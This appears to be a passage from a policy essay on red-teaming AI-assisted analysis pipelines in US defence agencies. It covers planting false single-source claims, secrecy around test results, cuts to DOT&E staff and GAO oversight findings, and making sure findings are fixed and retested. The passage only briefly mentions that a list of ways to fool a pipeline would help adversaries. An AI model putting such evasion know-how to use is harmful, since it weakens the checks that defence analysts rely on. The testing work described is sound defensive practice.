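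Mixing planted items into real work also makes the test more realistic, because people check more carefully when they know they are in an exercise. But a false item could reach a minister, so one officer would have to hold the full list and compare it with every product before release. The agency would also have to remove every planted item from the archive. Staff may resent the practice, but they are more likely to accept it if managers say openly that it happens and use the results to repair the pipeline, not to punish whoever missed an item.

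Secrecy limits who can learn from a test. The Pentagon wouldn't name the three models in its medical pilot or say much about their faults, according to DefenseScoop. It masked the names to avoid bias during the evaluation, and a detailed list of ways to fool an agency's pipeline would help an adversary. But other agencies that use the same model won't learn what to fix. If they receive only a playbook for testing, each has to find the faults itself, so cleared officials also need a way to share the findings.

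The Pentagon is also short of testers. Its research and engineering office, USD(R&E), admits in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that the tools for assessing AI are still emerging. Bertuca's January 2025 article, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, reported that the department's independent weapons-testing office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), already lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against technologies such as AI. That May, Hegseth began cutting DOT&E's staff, and the office lost nearly 100 civilian posts.

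Between January and June 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effect of the cuts and found that they "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Some of the remaining officers have taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they don't know. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) presents this as a risk that faulty systems will reach troops, not as evidence that any have. DOT&E, a SABER partner that might take over DARPA's methods, now has fewer people to use them.

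Even a well-run test is useful only if someone acts on the findings. In an assessment of the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a set of systems for military cyber operations, DOT&E repeated recommendations to US Cyber Command from its fiscal 2023 and 2024 reports. DOT&E still had too little data to judge whether the architecture was effective or could withstand an attack. This isn't an AI programme, and the repetition doesn't prove that the command ignored the recommendations, since some repairs take years. But an AI pipeline changes much faster. An agency may have twice replaced the model described in a 2024 finding without fixing the weakness in how the draft displays its sources.

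An agency can make this less likely by arranging, before the exercise begins, for each finding to have an owner, a deadline and money for a retest. The red team should close a finding only after planting new single-source claims and seeing analysts catch them. The owner's report that the display has changed shouldn't be enough to close it.
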